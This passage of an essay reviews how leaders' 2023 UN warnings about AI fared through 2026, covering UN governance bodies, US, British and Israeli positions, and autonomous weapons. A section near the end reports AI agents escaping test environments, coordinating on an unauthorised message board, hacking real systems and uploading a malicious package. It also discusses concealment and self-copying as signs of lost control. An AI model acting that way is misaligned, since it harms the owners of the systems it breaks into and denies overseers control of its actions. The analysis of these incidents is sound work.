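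The Assembly took almost another year to agree on how the panel and the dialogue would work. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks, and the Assembly adopted the result in August 2025. Spain also gave €3 million, and Valencia became the seat of a UN "AI for Humanity Lab", according to a statement from the Spanish prime minister's office, *Pedro Sánchez supports the UN's push for multilateral governance of Artificial Intelligence* (La Moncloa, 2025). A month later, the Assembly's president, Baerbock, said in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (2025) that member states agreed AI was "too important to be left to just a privileged few".

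That same week Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China supported the UN but also wanted an institution of its own, and in July 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

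The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva in July 2026, with nearly 4,000 participants. According to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' machine transcript of the opening, Guterres drew three warnings from the panel's first report: AI was spreading too fast for institutions to keep up, a few companies and countries held most of the power, and AI-generated lies could be as persuasive as the truth. He said existing institutions were "not ready for machines that decide", which is closer to a warning about loss of control than anything he told the Assembly in 2023. He asked for common safety baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks, and repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

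Only one of the three models Guterres named in 2023, the climate panel, had a UN counterpart for AI by then. That counterpart, the scientific panel, is faster than the climate panel because it reports every year, but it is not allowed to prescribe policy. The common baselines Guterres asked for in Geneva would need a body more like the civil aviation organization, and the Global Dialogue is not set up to negotiate them. Estonia's ambassador, who co-chairs the Dialogue, said the aim was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them". The Dialogue's next meeting is due in New York in 2027.

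According to the United Nations transcript, Guterres told the Geneva meeting that people could still set the terms on which they live with machines, but that the door "will not stay open long". His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will be in office when the dialogue next meets.

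## Whether the warnings lasted and what events have shown

Fifteen days after Netanyahu warned the General Assembly about machines that could control humans, Hamas attacked Israel, and the war that followed dominated his later speeches. In September 2024 he told the Assembly that his country was "fighting for its life". Netanyahu (2024), in *Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's speech at the UN General Assembly*, again spoke of Moses, the blessing and the curse, but no longer applied them to AI. He listed AI after energy, water and agriculture as a field in which Israel and Saudi Arabia could cooperate. He also joked that in an age of AI some might dispute King Solomon's saying that there was nothing new under the sun, but there was "definitely nothing new at the United Nations".

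The United Nations summary of Netanyahu's 2025 speech, which is mostly about Iran, Gaza and the hostages, does not mention AI. This is weak evidence that he left it out, because the UN's 2023 summary omitted his gravest warnings. *Benjamin Netanyahu's UN speech fails to land in Israel* (Helm, 2026) reports that in 2026 he spoke for 40 minutes and attacked Turkey, Qatar, France, Britain and Syria. *Israel's Netanyahu denounces enemies, allies in fiery UN speech* (Walton, 2026) notes that he was facing a difficult reelection campaign. Reporters did not lead with any remarks he may have made about AI.

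The war largely explains why Netanyahu did not repeat his warning. He could hardly have spent six minutes on AI while Israeli citizens were hostages in Gaza. Zelenskyy was also at war and gave a starker warning about AI in 2025 than in 2023, but drones were central to his war. Still, Netanyahu did mention AI in 2024, but only to cite a benefit and make a joke. He may well have still believed that machines could take control, but he apparently did not feel that he had to keep saying so.

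### Biden, then Trump

Joe Biden continued to warn about AI, though vaguely. In 2024 he spoke of its "profound risks", much as he had a year earlier, and said there might be "no greater test of our leadership" than how governments dealt with AI, Just Security reported. He was clearest about the risk of disinformation.

In 2025 Donald Trump, back in office, told the Assembly that AI could be one of the great things ever but could also be dangerous, and he proposed an AI system to check that countries were obeying the ban on biological weapons. By September 2026 he was more hostile to outside control. He said the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that AI would now be called "super intelligence", according to Altoona Mirror's *World leaders diverge on AI at UN General Assembly* (2026), an AP report. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards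 at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in".

He did admit that superintelligence, like other major new technologies, brought challenges, and said his government would watch it closely. But he argued against worrying more, saying that the people raising the alarm were the same ones who had said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Few of them were the same people, since the best-known people warning about AI are computer scientists. The 12-year figure comes from a 2018 UN climate report, which said that emissions had to fall steeply by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C and did not predict that everyone would die.

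Trump's new name is also confusing because he used it for AI in general, including products already on sale, not just for the kind of system Dowden feared.

### Britain under two more prime ministers

Dowden's party lost power in July 2024. Keir Starmer, the new Labour prime minister, opened that year's speech with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UK government, *UNGA general debate*, 2024). His deputy, Lammy, opened the 2025 speech with a message from the King on the UN's eightieth birthday (*The United Kingdom does not stand up for one nation's rights*). Neither man built his speech around AI, as Dowden had. In June 2026, Starmer said it was tempting to jump to what might be around the corner, but that he wanted to start with "what we do know" (*Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*).

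Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July. That month, Naughton (2026) wondered in *The six principles of AI* whether Burnham had thought much about AI, since he had "been keeping it to himself". In September, Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and warned that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before 2030. Darren Jones, a former minister, then asked Burnham and Guterres for a new treaty, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

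*'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) quotes Burnham's first speech to the Assembly, on 22 September: "We've all heard the warnings, which we must heed". He promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a single set of global principles and standards for AI. He also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, whose president had rejected global control of AI a few hours earlier.

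On 30 November Burnham went further, telling a committee of MPs that countries had to agree on one principle, that humans must always keep control of AI. He read from a letter he had just received from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and whether AI systems might eventually design better successors without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace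 human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI. Unlike Dowden, who said he did not believe anyone could "hold back the tide", Burnham proposed a limit that AI development must not cross. But he has not said how anyone would know that a company had crossed it, or what would happen next. For example, it is debatable whether a model that writes most of its successor's code, supervised by a few engineers, is still under human control.

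### "Killer robots" and "super intelligence"

In 2023 governments disagreed about which danger mattered most and who should write the rules, but nobody argued against writing them together. By 2026 the United States was arguing against it. Guterres wanted to ban autonomous weapons, which he called "killer robots", while Trump was defending a whole industry against regulation. AP summed up the opening day of that year's debate as "killer robots versus super intelligence", which was a little misleading because a government could agree with both men by banning the weapons and leaving chatbots unregulated.

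Guterres's position had also shifted. In 2023 he said, ambiguously, that AI might lead to "more danger than we can control". In 2024 he named the climate crisis and AI as two existential threats, and shortly before the 2026 debate he listed "runaway AI" as one of three. He now wanted countries to prepare for the "responsible pacing of AI", which is much closer to the pause that Netanyahu and Dowden had dismissed. He could also cite the UN's new scientific panel, whose experts saw a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm.

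France had apparently said nothing about AI in 2023. Three years later its foreign minister chaired the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had nevertheless made a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents, so it was willing to discuss accidents with its main rival, as Netanyahu had hoped the leading nations would.

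Leaders still raised the older concerns about fairness. Lula accused a handful of companies of running "a race with no ethical boundaries". South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned that AI would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it. Emmanuel Macron wanted every region to have its own computing power and models, and said France would join the race to build frontier AI.

In 2025 Guterres repeated that he wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, the deadline Gaston Browne had also set. They will not get one by then. On 21 November 2026 governments in Geneva agreed only to start developing rules, gave experts two more years to draft them, and left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

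### What a speech can show about belief

Khalilur Rahman closed the 2026 debate by saying that trust "must be earned through consistency between words and deeds", according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). That consistency is also a useful test of whether a leader meant what he said.

A UN speech is weak evidence of what the speaker personally believes. Officials draft it, ministries ask for sentences to be included, and the leader may care deeply about one page and hardly notice the next. The speaker is also addressing voters, allies and investors. Most importantly, Netanyahu and Dowden had almost nothing to lose by saying in 2023 that AI was dangerous, and doing so helped both present their countries as leaders in the field.

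Israel's three years of silence are only weak evidence about whether its government fears losing control of AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that a government truly has this fear. Suppose also that 30% of governments with the fear mention it in a given speech, and that 10% of the others do so because the subject is in the news. A worried government is then three times as likely to give the warning as an unworried one, so hearing it should raise the observer's estimate to about 43%. Silence should lower the estimate only to about 16%, because most worried governments would also say nothing.

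If the government then does something expensive that 30% of worried governments would do but only 3% of unworried ones, the estimated chance that it is worried rises to about 71%. This is why spending, laws and signed agreements are better evidence of worry than speeches, provided the government would not have wanted them anyway. A large budget for building AI doesn't meet that condition, because it shows ambition rather than fear.

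Britain does best on this test. In 2023 it gave £100 million to the taskforce that Dowden praised, which became the AI Security Institute, whose letter Burnham read out in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that both Conservative and Labour governments built up Britain's expertise in AI during those years. Some of the money was meant to help British companies, but officials probably wouldn't fund a body that tests models for dangers unless they thought the dangers were real. Britain has done less on legislation. Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*.

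Within six weeks of his 2023 speech, Biden issued an order requiring companies to report their safety tests of the largest models to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The speech may have been a fair guide to Biden's own view, but the fear he expressed was his administration's and not the settled view of the United States.

Israel's record is less clear. In September 2024, Israel, Britain and the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with an exemption for national security, so it addresses Netanyahu's worry about "the disruption of democracy" much more directly than his worries about war or machines in control.

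Repeating a warning is also evidence, but weaker evidence if a speechwriter has merely copied last year's paragraph. It counts for more when a new governing party says the same thing, as in Britain, or when a government returns to one particular fear. Iceland warned of AI-driven disinformation in 2025, as it had in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 5 of UNGA80*. In the same list of remarks, Singapore says AI is useful for preventing conflicts and generally needs guardrails, but the list does not include its foreign minister's careful argument about accidental wars.

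### AI agents that broke into real systems

The clearest test of the warnings about control came in 2026. In July a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN's scientific panel described the case in September, as the General Assembly opened. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) gives such incidents and insiders' warnings as the reason AI became a major topic that week.

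Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. In each, testers were measuring how well a Claude model could attack computer systems. They had told the model that it was in a simulation, but a faulty configuration had connected it to the internet, so it broke into real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public repository where programmers download software. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. British government testers had reported a separate incident. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

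Dowden had listed "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment" as the main risks, and Anthropic's cases combined the last two. The open connection was misadventure, caused by human error. What the models did with it was misalignment, because they carried on when a human security tester who noticed that the target seemed to be a real company would have stopped and asked.

The incidents fell short of a full loss of control. The models acted against their makers' wishes, but nobody has reported that the companies were unable to stop them. Concealment could leave a company unable to do so, because engineers can fix a reckless model if they can see what it did, but they may never learn that a deceptive one needs fixing. Anthropic's finding is therefore reassuring, although it concerns only four cases and the company was reviewing its own product. The OpenAI agents' private message board is more worrying,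 since they had found a way to coordinate that nobody had given them.

By 2026 governments were dealing with small examples of losing control of AI, a danger Dowden had expected listeners to dismiss as science fiction in 2023. None of these examples is close to machines controlling humanity. The underlying scientific problem has also lasted. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September 2025 that researchers did not know how to reliably align and control even existing models, according to United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The letter to Burnham 14 months later was hardly more encouraging.

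### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2023, Dowden used the Millennium Prize Problems to illustrate how much AI might discover. He said frontier AI would provide at least some of the answers to such questions "in our lifetimes", and it did so about three years later.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory's lightest particles have more than zero mass, and it was still unsolved in late November. In Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human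 work behind it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers.

Dowden was right, and if anything too cautious. The results also support, at least for mathematicians, Netanyahu's claim that people would have only a few years to adapt. They are weaker evidence about the other benefits the two men promised, or about Dowden's hope that AI would help to "beat climate change". A computer can check a proof soon after an AI system writes it, but a new drug needs years of trials, and a power station needs a site, a permit and a builder.

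The proofs are also relevant to his fears because they show that, in at least one demanding field, AI can now do what the best human experts had failed to do for generations. He had argued that AI would be both useful and hard to control because it could become more intelligent than people.

### The gap in access

Leaders of poorer countries had feared that their countries would be left with the risks of AI and few of the benefits. Internet access, the most basic measure, has improved. The UN's estimate of the number of people offline fell from 2.6 billion in 2023 to 2.2 billion in November 2025, although part of the difference comes from revisions to the data. About 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 23% in low-income countries.

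The gap in the use of AI itself was smaller, but it was not closing. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1% in the global South. Six months earlier, the figures were 22.9% and 13.1%. The gap widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, while the ratio stayed at about 1.75 to 1. Microsoft sells AI and infers use partly from its own products, so the figures are rough.

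The divide is much wider in the hardware needed to build AI. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of those that other organisations could use. Later evidence also supports Olaf Scholz's other worry, that algorithms would take account of only part of reality. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the Security Council in 2025 that leading models still performed worse in many languages other than English and reflected narrow cultural assumptions.

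The leaders who spoke about access were right that the benefits of AI would arrive unevenly, but a Zambian with a phone can use it far more easily than most of them might have guessed. Zambia may still never have much say in how companies build AI.

### Claims that nobody can yet check

Netanyahu said that machines could "eventually" control humans but gave no date, so even ten years without this happening would not prove him wrong. The claim that AI could cause extinction is also hard to test, because nobody would be left to confirm it. Governments can judge it only from indirect signs, such as whether models resist correction, hide what they are doing or copy themselves to places where nobody can delete them. The 2026 incidents were worrying on some of these points and reassuring on others.

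Balakrishnan's warning that AI would make unintended wars more likely is also untested, because major wars are too rare for a change in their frequency to show up in three years. A near miss would be better evidence, but armed forces tend to keep those secret. For example, it took years for the public to learn what Stanislav Petrov had done in 1983.

It is too early to judge Meloni's fear that more and more people would "no longer be necessary". Her worst case depended on machines that could do nearly all mental work, and such machines are much closer than they were when she spoke. The end to scarcity that Netanyahu described depends on the same machines and on a great many farms and factories.
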